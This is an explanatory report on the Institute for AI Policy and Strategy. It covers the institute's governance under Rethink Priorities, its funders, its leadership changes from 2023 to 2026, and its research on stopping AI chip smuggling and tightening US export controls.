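# The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS): its leaders, legal status and research since 2023

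## What the institute is and who controls and funds it

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) is a nonpartisan think tank that researches AI policy, mainly for policymakers in Washington. It grew out of the AI team of Rethink Priorities (RP), a research nonprofit based in California, and took its own name in the autumn of 2023. IAPS publishes reports and memos, briefs officials and runs a fellowship for people who want to work in AI policy. It has offices in Washington and London, and many of its staff work remotely.

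IAPS's work often refers to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and compute, meaning the chips and data centres that developers use to train and run AI models. It also refers to export controls, which are US rules that require a seller to get a licence before sending certain goods, in this case advanced AI chips, to certain countries or buyers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs these controls. RP is IAPS's fiscal sponsor, which means that RP, a registered charity, receives money for IAPS and takes legal responsibility for it, so IAPS needs no legal body of its own.

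### From research team to institute

In June 2023 RP's AI Governance and Strategy team had 11 staff. It had recently narrowed its work to four workstreams: compute governance, China, lab governance (what AI companies could do to reduce the dangers of their own models) and US regulations. The workstreams were very small, with only one researcher on China, and most had started that spring. The team was also moving from long strategic research to short papers and briefings, because government interest in AI had grown faster than the team expected and slow research was going out of date.

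RP then turned the team into an institute, which it announced in Rethink Priorities' *Introducing the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy*. IAPS began publishing research in late September 2023, according to Matsakis (2023), *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* (Semafor, 20 October 2023). IAPS's own launch post, also titled *Introducing the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy*, mentions work "planned for 2024". Some directories wrongly date the launch to 2024, possibly because funders made the first grants in the institute's own name early that year.

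At launch IAPS had three teams: AI regulation, compute governance, and international governance and China. Lab governance no longer had its own team. IAPS's home page, *Securing a Positive Future in a World With Powerful AI*, now lists three areas: Frontier Security, Compute Policy and International Strategy. The last two are recognisably the old compute and international teams. Frontier Security covers AI-enabled hacking, research on making AI reliable in high-stakes uses, and preparation for AI-related emergencies. By autumn 2026 the research lead for compute policy was also setting up a workstream on institutional resilience, according to IAPS's *AI Policy Fellowship Spring 2027*.

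The institute has also changed how it describes its purpose. In 2023 its mission was "reducing risks" from the development and deployment of advanced AI. It now offers to help policymakers and industry leaders "protect innovation while navigating high-magnitude risks and opportunities". The change matches a political shift that IAPS (2025) observed in its year-end review, with policy placing more emphasis on innovation, infrastructure and the spread of AI.

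### What RP does and what IAPS decides

IAPS is not legally independent of Rethink Priorities (RP), although people often say it became independent in 2023. In its policy statement, *Governance*, the institute names RP as its fiscal sponsor and describes itself as "accountable to Rethink Priorities' Board of Directors". RP is a 501(c)(3), a tax-exempt charity under the US tax code.

When a foundation funds IAPS, Rethink Priorities (RP), as the registered charity, receives the grant. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), for instance, lists IAPS as the recipient and RP as the "receiving charity". In *Benefits and Perks* (2025), a document for IAPS employees, RP describes itself as the body that "legally supports IAPS" and sets out the health insurance, leave and other benefits that it provides on the institute's behalf. RP's operations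 department handles the institute's day-to-day administration, and RP's board holds the final authority.

RP does similar work for other groups. Rethink Priorities' *Special Projects* lists the services its sponsorship programme offers: receiving tax-exempt grants, hiring people through its US and UK legal entities (or through an intermediary employer in other countries), running payroll and accounts, handling contracts, and managing tax and legal compliance. Fees for new projects typically start at 14%. IAPS began inside RP, so it may well pay a different fee.

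IAPS directs its own research. It has its own executive director, follows its own research agendas, publishes under its own name and picks its own fellows. It is less clear how far RP's board could intervene in that research. IAPS calls intellectual independence a core value, but its written policy on independence is about donors and has no procedure for disagreements between the institute and its sponsor. Because IAPS is not a separate legal entity, RP's board would presumably settle a serious dispute.

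The latest dated evidence of this arrangement is the IAPS web page that announced O'Brien's *After Mythos*, a set of national security proposals from 14 May 2026. Its footer reads "IAPS is a project fiscally sponsored by Rethink Priorities", and there is no sign that IAPS separated from RP between then and December. Some projects have left RP's sponsorship, and RP counts among them Epoch, which studies trends in AI, and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. RP also has its own AI Strategy Team, which is separate from IAPS but easy to confuse with it.

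### Where the money comes from

Most of the institute's known funding comes from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that draws primarily on the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Matsakis reported that by October 2023 Open Philanthropy had spent more than $330 million on preventing harm from future AI models. That included $2.7 million to RP in 2022 to study AI governance, before IAPS existed under its own name.

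In January 2024 Open Philanthropy recommended $3,011,895 for the institute's salaries, running costs and training of researchers. It updated this figure in July 2024, but the older one, $2,916,898, still circulates. In April 2024 it added $828,049 for the same purposes. A much larger award of $11,510,081 over two years followed in April 2025, according to the grant notice, *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy* (2025), from Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation. This award was for general support, so IAPS can decide how to spend it. It comes to nearly $5.8 million a year, which is large next to RP's own core budget of $7.5 million for 2026.

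The second funder is Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, who gives through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The fund asks a panel of evaluators to estimate how much good each further dollar would do at each applicant. Tallinn decides how much weight to give each evaluator, and software combines the estimates and weights into recommended amounts. In 2025 this process produced $572,000 for IAPS, of which $272,000 is unconditional and $300,000 is a matching pledge that Tallinn pays only if other donors give too. The evaluators disagreed a good deal, with three people on the fund's "Freedom" track accounting for $538,000 of the total and the six on its main track for $34,000.

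These four awards in the institute's name total about $15.9 million, and Open Philanthropy recommended roughly 96% of that. Gifts from individuals would lower that share by an unknown amount. The Survival and Flourishing Fund planned to announce its next recommendations in autumn 2026, but no award to IAPS from that round is known. The two-year Open Philanthropy grant should run out around spring 2027 unless the funder renews it.

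Since its launch, IAPS has had a rule against accepting money from for-profit organisations. This excludes the AI developers and chipmakers whose business its proposals would affect. The institute also turns down any funding that, in its own judgment, might compromise its intellectual independence. Both rules still allow technology founders to give through their foundations, which provide nearly all of the institute's known funding.

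Some directories also list governments among the institute's funders. IAPS contradicts this in its current policy, which is undated, by attributing its funding "solely" to philanthropic nonprofits and individual donors. In an account of its first fellows, IAPS said that the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, had commissioned a project to build a platform where governments could share knowledge about AI safety policy. It is unclear whether the agency paid for the work, and if so, whom it paid. A UN agency is not a government, and none of the published grants comes from a government, so the project is not enough to support the directories' claim.

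### The argument over the funders

Effective altruism is a movement that encourages donors to use data and reasoning to do the most good they can. Some of its members prioritize preventing catastrophes, including ones that AI might cause. Critics say a few donors close to the movement have used their money to gain outsized influence in Washington's debate on AI.

In a 2023 article, Matsakis placed IAPS among several new and well-financed think tanks, most of them linked to effective altruism, and traced its money through RP to Open Philanthropy. A person familiar with the matter told her that IAPS was coordinating with the Center for a New American Security, an established think tank that had also taken Open Philanthropy's money. She argued that groups like IAPS belong to one ideological tradition, whose main concern is that AI might displace humans as the most powerful entities on Earth.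 She wanted lawmakers to hear from people outside that "bubble" too. Other critics at the time were uneasy that Open Philanthropy's money, passed through a separate nonprofit, paid the salaries of technology fellows in Senate offices. They feared that attention to long-term dangers would distract Congress from rules that would bind technology companies immediately.

Two years later the attack came from David Sacks, a venture capitalist and President Trump's adviser on AI, who wanted fewer rules. He blamed public distrust of AI on a $1 billion campaign by a "Doomer Industrial Complex". He drew on the work of Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has mapped hundreds of groups concerned with AI risk and identified Open Philanthropy as by far their largest donor. Fortune's article on the dispute, *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025), does not mention IAPS. Open Philanthropy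 told Fortune that AI had enormous potential but posed unprecedented risks, and that it supported "thoughtful nonpartisan work" on managing them. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, called the reality "more fragmented and less sinister" than Sacks's picture and added that a risk is no less serious because some wealthy people believe in it.

Adelstein is right about that, but the point doesn't address the more plausible worry that funding influences which subjects IAPS studies. IAPS gets about 96% of its known grant money on one funder's recommendation, so it would struggle to pursue an agenda that the funder thought unimportant. This worry is about incentives, and neither Matsakis nor Sacks offered evidence that Open Philanthropy had shaped a particular finding. Sacks's version also fits IAPS poorly because the institute contributed to the Trump administration's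 AI Action Plan in 2025 and says some of the plan's provisions reflect its recommendations.

IAPS did not respond to Matsakis's request for comment. Its existing public answer is its funding policy, which bans corporate money, and its description of itself as nonpartisan. The ban is a good reply to a charge of industry capture, but these critics do not make that charge.

### The fellowship

Besides research, IAPS trains people for careers in AI policy through a paid three-month fellowship. The first round, in 2024, had 12 fellows, some of whom worked with outside organisations. Two helped The Future Society, another AI policy nonprofit, with its contributions to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. In 2025, IAPS chose 29 fellows from more than 5,600 applicants. The 2026 cohort has 28 members, ten of them senior fellows, according to the profiles in IAPS's *2026 AI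 Policy Fellows*. The cohort includes undergraduates, a US Marine Corps pilot, an official at the UK AI Security Institute and a German parliamentary leader.

The next fellowship round runs from 22 February to 14 May 2027, and IAPS expects to take up to 45 people. Fellows receive $18,000 and senior fellows $24,000, plus $3,000 if they work from the Washington or London office. Everyone spends two weeks in Washington and then ten weeks with a mentor, either writing a piece of research or doing practical policy work such as organising workshops and drafting memos. Former fellows have taken jobs in government, in industry, at think tanks such as RAND and the Institute for Progress, and at IAPS itself. Sumaya Nur Adan, from the first cohort, later co-founded the Centre for AI Security and Access, another group whose grants go through RP.

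## Who has led the institute, 2023 to 2026

RP's board has the final say over IAPS, but IAPS has its own leaders. It started with co-directors, later had two acting co-directors, and since October 2025 has had a single executive director, Jenny Marron. Michael Aird and Peter Wildeford, the two best-known figures from its early days, now work elsewhere, although some web pages still give their old titles.

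### The co-directors

In mid-2023 Michael Aird and Amanda El-Dakhakhni jointly led the RP team that became IAPS. Aird had worked at the Center on Long-Term Risk and the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He stepped down soon after the launch. He was a co-director until November 2023, according to a short IAPS profile, *Michael Aird*. By early 2025 he was a technology and security policy fellow at RAND, a large American policy research organisation, and an adviser to IAPS. He is now AI Program Director at Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors.

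El-Dakhakhni stayed, and in September 2025 she still had the title of Acting Co-Director, responsible for compute governance and external affairs, according to IAPS's *Amanda El-Dakhakhni*. She is a lawyer by training and worked in the US Senate, a US Attorney's office and the Obama White House. She then spent several years advising technology companies, including Uber and Cruise, the self-driving car division of General Motors.

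The other acting co-director was Zoe Williams, according to an undated biography from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), *Zoe Williams*. She came to AI policy from the technology industry, where she managed analytics and product teams. One of her larger projects was research on language-processing software that involved 13 teams on four continents.

It is unclear when the two took their acting titles. If they did so when Aird left, IAPS had temporary leaders for almost two years. It won its largest grant in that time, so the arrangement evidently did not deter its main funder.

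Another manager, Shaun Ee, who had coordinated cybersecurity policy for Singapore's public sector, led IAPS's dealings with policymakers and industry for a time, according to the FAS page *Shaun Ee*. He also guided the institute's Policy and Standards team, which worked on safeguards for advanced AI through companies' voluntary commitments, technical standards and regulation. Policy and Standards is no longer one of its research areas.

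### Peter Wildeford

Wildeford co-founded both IAPS and its sponsor, Rethink Priorities (RP). He worked for about five years as a data scientist and software engineer before starting RP with Marcus Davis, and the two ran it as co-CEOs from 2018. When RP later made Davis its sole CEO, it announced that Wildeford would stay at RP to work on AI projects and would "continue" as Chief Advisory Executive of IAPS. He had therefore held a senior role at IAPS while he was still co-CEO of its sponsor.

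IAPS has not explained in detail what a Chief Advisory Executive did, but Wildeford often spoke for the institute. In late 2024, for example, IAPS's *The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy Welcomes Jennifer Marron* included his comment on her arrival but none from either acting co-director.

Wildeford became Chief Strategy Officer in October 2025, to guide the institute's long-term vision and research priorities, according to IAPS's *The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy Appoints Jenny Marron*. IAPS still gave him that title at the end of December, but by 14 April 2026 its team page showed him among the affiliates. He therefore probably left the role between January and mid-April. In May, the website of MATS, a programme that pairs new AI safety researchers with mentors, listed him as Head of Policy at the AI Policy Network. His IAPS profile page, *Peter Wildeford*, still called him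 Chief Strategy Officer in June, which explains why some directories have his job wrong.

The AI Policy Network is an advocacy group that tries to build support in both parties for policies that would prepare the United States for superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human abilities), according to MATS's *Peter Wildeford*. Wildeford leads its policy development, while Mark Beall, the first AI policy director at the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, handles its relations with Congress and the executive branch, according to FAS's *Mark Beall, Jr*. Wildeford thus moved from a research institute to a group that campaigns for particular policies. The two organisations already had some contact, since IAPS featured Beall alongside Marron in a July 2025 item about the Trump administration's AI Action Plan.

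Wildeford's public views are his own, not positions of IAPS. He is a prominent forecaster, ranked in the top 20 on Metaculus, a website where people compete to predict events. On the Future of Life Institute Podcast in 2026, he argued that AI is neither a bubble nor a "normal technology", meaning one that changes society gradually, as electricity and other inventions did. He also discussed the lag between what AI can do and how widely people use it, its effects on jobs, and its growing hacking abilities. In an earlier interview, Audible's *Peter Wildeford on AI Policy and Forecasting*, his subjects included the US government's forecasting record and how it could bring forecasters into its work.

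Wildeford has pressed AI companies to disclose more about risk. In April 2025 he commented on a Google safety report for a TechCrunch article, *Google's latest AI model report lacks key safety details, experts say*, which IAPS shared. One of the projects he has since offered to MATS fellows is to turn emerging technical standards into something "the government could require". He wants such ideas ready for "future policy windows", when politicians are willing to act.

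### Jenny Marron and the 2025 reorganisation

Marron held several posts at the State Department between 2010 and 2019, where she led teams that worked on reducing violence, supporting peace processes and using data to monitor instability around the world. She also served on the staff of the White House National Security Council (NSC), which advises the president on foreign and security policy. Later she led advocacy and policy at InterAction, a coalition of aid organisations, according to *Jennifer Marron*, a biography from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS).

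She joined IAPS in October 2024 as Director of Policy and Engagement to build partnerships and bring its research to policymakers. A year later IAPS made her Executive Director, which ended the period of acting leadership.

As Executive Director, Marron sets the institute's strategic direction and guides its dealings with government, industry and civil society, according to IAPS's *Jennifer Marron*. Williams, who became Managing Director in the same reorganisation, supervises the research day to day. She is responsible for all three research teams and for organisational planning, according to IAPS's *Zoe Williams*. Neither description specifies who approves a report before publication. Both overlap with the strategy role that IAPS created for Wildeford, who has no known successor as Chief Strategy Officer. Marron has probably taken on more of that work since he left.

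IAPS announced two other promotions alongside those of Marron and Williams:

- **Amanda El-Dakhakhni** became Director, at the head of the compute policy team, with a growing focus on policy engagement.
- **Renan Araujo** became Director of Programs, in charge of training, events and efforts to bring more people into AI policy.

IAPS called El-Dakhakhni's and Williams's moves promotions. Both received permanent titles, but they had jointly led the institute until then and no longer did.

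Araujo had previously led the International Strategy team. Earlier, he was chief of staff to appeal judges at a Brazilian state court, then worked at the Institute for Law and AI and managed AI research at RP. He was still Director of Programs in November 2026, when IAPS listed the fellowship and an event called the Alexandria Forum among his responsibilities.

Marron's promotion left her old job open. IAPS had posted a Policy Director vacancy by February 2026, and it announced Leigh Nolan's appointment between mid-April and mid-June. Nolan had spent 14 years in national security posts at the White House, the Defense Department and the State Department. Her most recent government work was on keeping essential defence functions running in a crisis, and she had also been acting deputy head of the Pentagon office for homeland defence and the Western Hemisphere. IAPS's *Leigh Nolan Appointed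 as Policy Director* lists duties close to Marron's in 2024: connecting research with policy, widening partnerships and building relationships with officials and companies.

### The research leads

In spring 2026, two people led Frontier Security, two led Compute Policy under El-Dakhakhni, and one led International Strategy. Some of these positions have since changed.

By March 2026, Brianna Rosen led the Frontier Security team as Research Director, a team Williams had once led. Her remit covered the team's work on hacking and emergencies, as well as partnerships between government and companies. According to IAPS's *Brianna Rosen*, she had worked at the NSC and in the Office of the Vice President, then run a programme on AI at Just Security, a law and policy forum at New York University.

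It is unclear whether Rosen still has the post. She co-wrote *After Mythos*, which IAPS published on 14 May 2026. But in July her Just Security biography listed her current jobs as executive editor there and executive director of an Oxford programme on cyber and technology policy, and did not mention IAPS. The biography may be out of date, or she may have returned to Just Security.

Her deputy is Nick Yap, whom IAPS promoted from Senior Research Manager to Deputy Director between April and June 2026. According to IAPS's *Nick Yap*, he came from the Atlantic Council, a foreign policy think tank, where he spent ten years helping the Digital Forensic Research Lab grow from two staff to 50. The lab studies online harms and the reliability of information. If Rosen has left, Yap is the most senior person known to be on the team.

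Diego Duchi became Associate Director for Compute Policy by early April 2026. According to IAPS's *Diego Duchi*, he was previously Head of AI Policy at the UK Treasury, where he advised the Chancellor of the Exchequer, Britain's finance minister. The team's research lead is Onni Aarne, a computer scientist who has worked on compute policy since 2022, first at RP. He is best known for his work on controls built into AI chips, including ways to check a chip's location. More recently, according to MATS, he has studied how to stop AI from helping a few people gain extreme power. This helps explain why he is setting up the workstream on institutional resilience.

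Their colleagues include Erich Grunewald, a former programmer who studies export controls and data centre security. Cassia King and Maxwell Roberts came from BIS, according to IAPS's *Compute Policy*.

Oliver Guest leads International Strategy. In April 2025 he was a research analyst on the team, according to IAPS's *Oliver Guest*. He became team lead after Araujo moved to programmes. He has degrees in modern languages and security studies.

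The table gives each leader's roles and the latest date for which there is evidence of the final post.

| Person | Roles at IAPS | Latest known post | As of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Aird | Co-director until November 2023, then adviser | AI Program Director, Longview Philanthropy | 2026 |
| Peter Wildeford | Co-founder; Chief Advisory Executive until October 2025; Chief Strategy Officer until early 2026 | Head of Policy, AI Policy Network | August 2026 |
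| Jenny Marron | Director of Policy and Engagement from October 2024; Executive Director from October 2025 | Executive Director | June 2026 |
| Zoe Williams | Acting co-director; head of Frontier Security; Managing Director from October 2025 | Managing Director | April 2026 |
| Amanda El-Dakhakhni | Acting co-director; Director from October 2025 | Director, Compute Policy | June 2026 |
| Renan Araujo | Head of International Strategy; Director of Programs from October 2025 | Director of Programs | November 2026 |
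| Leigh Nolan | Policy Director from spring 2026 | Policy Director | June 2026 |
| Brianna Rosen | Research Director, Frontier Security, by March 2026 | Unconfirmed | July 2026 |
| Nick Yap | Senior Research Manager, then Deputy Director | Deputy Director, Frontier Security | June 2026 |
| Diego Duchi | Associate Director by April 2026 | Associate Director, Compute Policy | June 2026 |
| Onni Aarne | Research lead | Research lead, Compute Policy | August 2026 |
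| Oliver Guest | Research analyst, then team lead | Lead, International Strategy | Spring 2026 |

### Former officials and the 2023 team

People with careers in national security now hold several of the institute's top posts. Marron and Nolan, who handle most of its relations with Washington, both worked at the White House and the State Department, and Rosen also came from the NSC. In 2023 the team's leaders were Aird, who had a research background, and El-Dakhakhni, who had worked in law, politics and technology companies.

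The newcomers know things that a small research team would struggle to learn by reading. Someone who has worked in an agency knows which office can act on a proposal and what it would need to do so. King and Roberts, for example, now study rules that their former employer enforces. But former officials may see AI mainly as a security problem and give less attention to other concerns, such as its effects on workers or consumers. However, the institute was already working on chips and China in 2023, and Frontier Security existed before Rosen took it over, so the recent hires look more like a result of the institute's interest in security than the cause.

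The research side has changed less. Williams, El-Dakhakhni, Aarne, Guest and Grunewald were all on the 2023 team, and between them they now supervise the research, run two of the three teams and do much of the technical work on chips. The third team, Frontier Security, had two leads in spring 2026, both from outside, and at least one may already have left.

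## Compute policy: keeping advanced chips under export control

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China, but large numbers have arrived there anyway. IAPS's compute policy team, under El-Dakhakhni, studies how the chips get there and what BIS could do about it. The team has also opposed some sales that the US government now allows.

### How chips get past the controls

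Nearly all known smuggling cases involve chips from Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market. Nvidia sells mainly to companies that build servers, and those servers can pass through several distributors and resellers before anyone uses them. Smugglers typically buy the servers through a shell company in Southeast or East Asia and ship them to China, sometimes labeled as tea or toys.

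*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) explains why BIS catches so few smugglers who use shell companies. It recounts a case from press reports in which a company in eastern China ordered about 2,400 H100s, then Nvidia's most advanced chip, for $120 million. A broker in Malaysia helped it set up a Malaysian company with its own website and email address, and rented space in a local data centre. The chips stayed there for some weeks in case Nvidia sent inspectors, then went to China. A shell company costs a few thousand dollars and takes days to set up, but uncovering it can take years. BIS had $55 million for all export enforcement in 2024 and one officer for Southeast Asia and Australasia. It also has little freedom to investigate inside China.

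Sellers have little reason to look harder at their customers' customers, because knowing less lowers their legal risk. They face criminal penalties only for wilful violations, and BIS reportedly hesitates to fine a company without evidence that it knew where its goods were going.

### How many chips

Erich Grunewald wrote an early IAPS report on chip smuggling with Michael Aird in 2023. That October, he and Tim Fist published *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* with the Center for a New American Security (CNAS). They estimated a 50% chance that a concerted effort would smuggle more than 12,500 chips in 2024. Their median estimate for 2024 in a June 2025 CNAS paper was about 140,000 chips.

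They had several kinds of evidence for the higher figure. China has a long record of obtaining restricted American technology, and its AI developers preferred American chips, having used Chinese ones for only two of 22 notable models. Six news outlets had reported large-scale smuggling. Grunewald and Fist also found 132 listings for banned chips on three Chinese websites, though they thought some were probably fake.

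To quantify this, they modelled two smuggling routes. In the first, small vendors sell chips bought through shell companies. The model assumes 38 to 150 vendors, each selling between 17 and 1,000 chips a month. The geometric midpoints of those ranges are about 75 vendors and 130 chips a month, which gives roughly 118,000 chips a year. In the second route, between one and ten cloud companies act as fronts, each buying 10,000 to 100,000 chips a year and sending 40% to 99% of them to China. They assigned a 75% chance that smugglers use only the vendor route, 20% that smugglers use both routes, and 5% that the whole framework is wrong. They then ran simulations that drew values at random from these ranges.

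The estimates ranged from 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips. At the median, smuggled chips made up 10% of the computing power for training AI that China acquired in 2024, with a range of 1% to 40%. Most of the uncertainty on the vendor route comes from sales per vendor, since the highest value in that range is almost 60 times the lowest. The authors also suspected that they had underestimated how hard smuggling is, which would make their figure too high. The 140,000 figure is an informed guess, but the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for tighter controls, quotes it without its range.

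Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a newer estimate of smuggling, up to the end of 2025. Its median is computing power equal to 660,000 H100s, about a third of China's total, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. For 2024 alone, its median is 169,000 chips, close to the earlier figure. This agreement is limited confirmation, because part of Epoch's model reuses Grunewald and Fist's assumptions about vendors. The other part starts from indictments and news reports of diverted shipments, which add up to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. These reports are better evidence of large-scale smuggling than the agreement between the estimates, although courts have not yet tested many of the allegations.

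### Checking where a chip is

Location verification is a technical check that an AI chip is in, or near, the place where its owner says it is. GPS is a poor way to do this, because equipment costing about $200 can fake the signal. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* recommends timing a message instead:

1. A trusted server in a known place sends the chip a challenge, such as a random number.
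2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back. The signature shows which chip replied.
3. The server measures the time between sending the challenge and receiving the reply. Signals have a maximum speed, so this time limits how far away the chip can be.

The chip can be no farther away than the signal's speed multiplied by half the round-trip time, because the signal travels both ways. If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds over optical fibre, where light covers about 200,000 km per second, the chip is at most 1,000 km away. A cheat might use a faster link, such as radio, but no signal can travel faster than light in a vacuum, about 300,000 km per second, so 1,500 km is a safer limit.

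A chip within 1,500 km of a server in Singapore cannot be in mainland China. Hanoi is less than 200 km from the Chinese border, so a server there would need a reply within about a millisecond to rule out China. The system therefore needs trusted servers close to the data centres it checks.

A fast reply shows that the chip is nearby, but a slow one shows very little, because the network may be congested or the owner may have delayed the reply. If no reply comes, the chip could be in China, broken or switched off. The check also can't identify who is using a chip, so it would not detect a Chinese customer renting one in Malaysia over the internet. It also depends on the key staying secret, and Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that someone with physical access to a chip might extract its key and let another device answer in its place. They propose recognising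 each chip by quirks in its hardware instead, but have tried this only on a small scale.

Nvidia objects mainly on security grounds and wants no "backdoors", "kill switches" or "spyware" in its chips. Supporters of the Chip Security Act, a bill that would make exporters secure their chips against smuggling, answer that its text rules out any requirement for a kill switch, as the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* points out. IAPS adds that the location check only lets owners prove roughly where their chips are. But IAPS's own report discusses "region locking", which would disable or slow a chip whose location the owner could not verify, so buyers have some reason to worry about what might follow. China's cybersecurity regulator has already questioned Nvidia about backdoors, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help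 fight chip smuggling* (2025). CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* warns that badly designed rules could make foreign customers lose trust in American technology.

Cost is a weaker objection. IAPS first estimated that a system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports another IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million annually. Even that is trivial for an industry in which a single chip can cost tens of thousands of dollars. Critics also say that redesigning chips takes two to three years, but IAPS thinks a software update could be ready in six months.

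Nvidia has since shown that the idea is practical. It built software that could indicate which country a chip is in, according to Reuters' *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* (2025). But installation would be optional, and a smuggler would not install it.

### Informants and private inspectors

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) often depends on luck to learn of export violations. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC made enough parts for Huawei, a Chinese company under US sanctions, to build more than a million AI chips. The authorities found out only after an independent firm took a Huawei chip apart. Grunewald (2025), in *A Whistleblower Incentive Program to Enforce U.S. Export Controls*, argues that BIS should pay insiders to come forward sooner.

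The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would set up a whistleblower programme for export control violations. Employees of exporters, server makers, resellers and data centres could report violations anonymously, and so could foreigners, which matters because most violations happen abroad. Anyone whose original information led to a penalty of more than $1 million would receive 10% to 30% of it. BIS can fine a company up to twice the value of a transaction, so an illegal $100 million shipment could lead to a $200 million fine and a reward of $20 million to $60 million. The rewards would come from a fund that BIS fills with fines, not from new government spending.

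The model is a programme that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator, has run since the early 2010s. It has paid informants more than $2.2 billion. Three of them shared $83 million for exposing misuse of customers' money at the brokerage Merrill Lynch, which paid $415 million to settle. Research suggests the programme has reduced fraud in financial reporting, though Grunewald says its effects are understudied.

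His biggest worry is that many smugglers are small foreign resellers with no US assets for BIS to seize. If BIS can't collect a fine, the informant gets nothing. Grunewald replies that many of the server makers and distributors involved are large companies with American assets. That is true, but the programme would then work better against careless big companies than against the shell companies that do much of the smuggling. IAPS's *Issue Brief* also warns that BIS might pursue unjust fines if it could spend the proceeds freely, so IAPS wants to limit the fund to rewards and the programme's running costs.

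The team has also proposed private inspectors. Under the plan in Grunewald's working paper, *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement*, foreign buyers of certain goods would hire a BIS-approved auditing firm. Its staff would visit data centres at random, count the servers and examine a few closely. The paper estimates that 70 inspections a month for every million chips would give a 95% chance of detecting the diversion of a random chip within six months. This would cost about $2.5 million a year, or 0.005% of the chips' price.

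That is roughly $3,000 per inspection, which seems low for a skilled visit to a foreign data centre, but the cost would still be tiny at ten times that figure. A more serious problem is that the buyer would choose and pay its own inspector. BIS would have to approve each audit plan and could punish a firm that did not follow it. By the paper's rough estimate, BIS would need 6 to 14 staff to run the scheme. It would also have to be willing to penalise auditors.

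### H200 sales and rented chips

In January 2026 BIS began reviewing applications to export Nvidia's H200, a more capable successor to the H100, and similar chips to China case by case (*Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China*, BIS, 2026). Until then it had normally refused them. A company may sell China at most half as many chips of a given model as it has sold for use in the United States. It must also certify that these sales will not delay American orders, and the Chinese buyer must provide a security plan. The government collects a 25% tariff.

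IAPS's *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s* estimates that the cap would allow sales of up to 900,000 chips to China and argues that BIS could not enforce the conditions once the chips were there. IAPS's later brief, *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, calculates that sales at the cap would raise China's total processing power by more than 250% over its projected 2026 level. IAPS also thinks the chips cannot be kept from China's military. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) similarly describes the rules as hard to audit and enforce. IAPS overstated its case when it wrote that BIS was giving China "millions" of chips, since its own estimate of the cap was 900,000.

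Sales started far below the cap. In February 2026 a Commerce official told Congress that, as far as he knew, the department had approved no sales, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia still hasn't sold a single H200 to China*. In April *Andrew Lohn Testimony* (2026) cited Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's statement that China had not bought any of the chips. Lohn thought Beijing was promoting Chinese chips even if that meant shortages. In October a Chinese university with military ties, on the US trade blacklist since 2001, bought two H200s from a Chinese supplier, according to AI Policy Daily's *Huang resigns as Nvidia CEO* (2026), which summarised a Reuters investigation. Two chips hardly matter militarily, but the purchase supports IAPS's point that BIS has little control over who ends up using them.

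Chinese companies can also rent advanced chips in other countries through cloud services, which current law generally permits. IAPS addressed this in *Cloud Compute: A Policy Escalation Framework* and in *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief on the bill of that name. According to the brief, reported rentals could raise China's access to advanced computing power by about 60% in 2026. BIS has long held that its powers do not cover cloud services, and the bill would extend them to cover those services.

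IAPS thinks the Senate's version is too narrow because it covers only customers who rent raw computing power. A company could avoid it by training a model on a managed platform, where the cloud provider handles more of the software. IAPS would cover those platforms too. The House version passed by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, according to Introl's *Remote Access Security Act*, and appears to cover ordinary online software as well. That could let BIS control who may use American AI models, and IAPS wants Congress to set careful limits if it grants that power. Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that industry groups and foreign governments are wary of the whole approach.

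### IAPS's influence on the bills and the AI Action Plan

IAPS says that both the Chip Security Act and the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act incorporate its research. The claim is plausible for the Chip Security Act. IAPS had published its report on location verification before the bill appeared in May 2025, and the original version would have required location checks within six months. But the version that a House committee approved in March 2026 is weaker. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) explains that this version allows a year and lets the Commerce Department choose among several methods, including location checks and periodic on-site audits.

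There is less evidence that IAPS influenced the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act. Senators introduced it in April 2025, two months before Grunewald publicly argued for a whistleblower programme in an article and in a paper with Fist. IAPS may have advised the sponsors privately, but other groups also recommended the idea, and no known independent account credits IAPS with either bill.

IAPS also sees its recommendations in the location verification and research provisions of the Trump administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan. The plan does include an instruction for officials to explore location checks on advanced chips. But CNAS had promoted the same idea, so IAPS's claim to have "contributed" is easier to support than a claim to have caused the provision.

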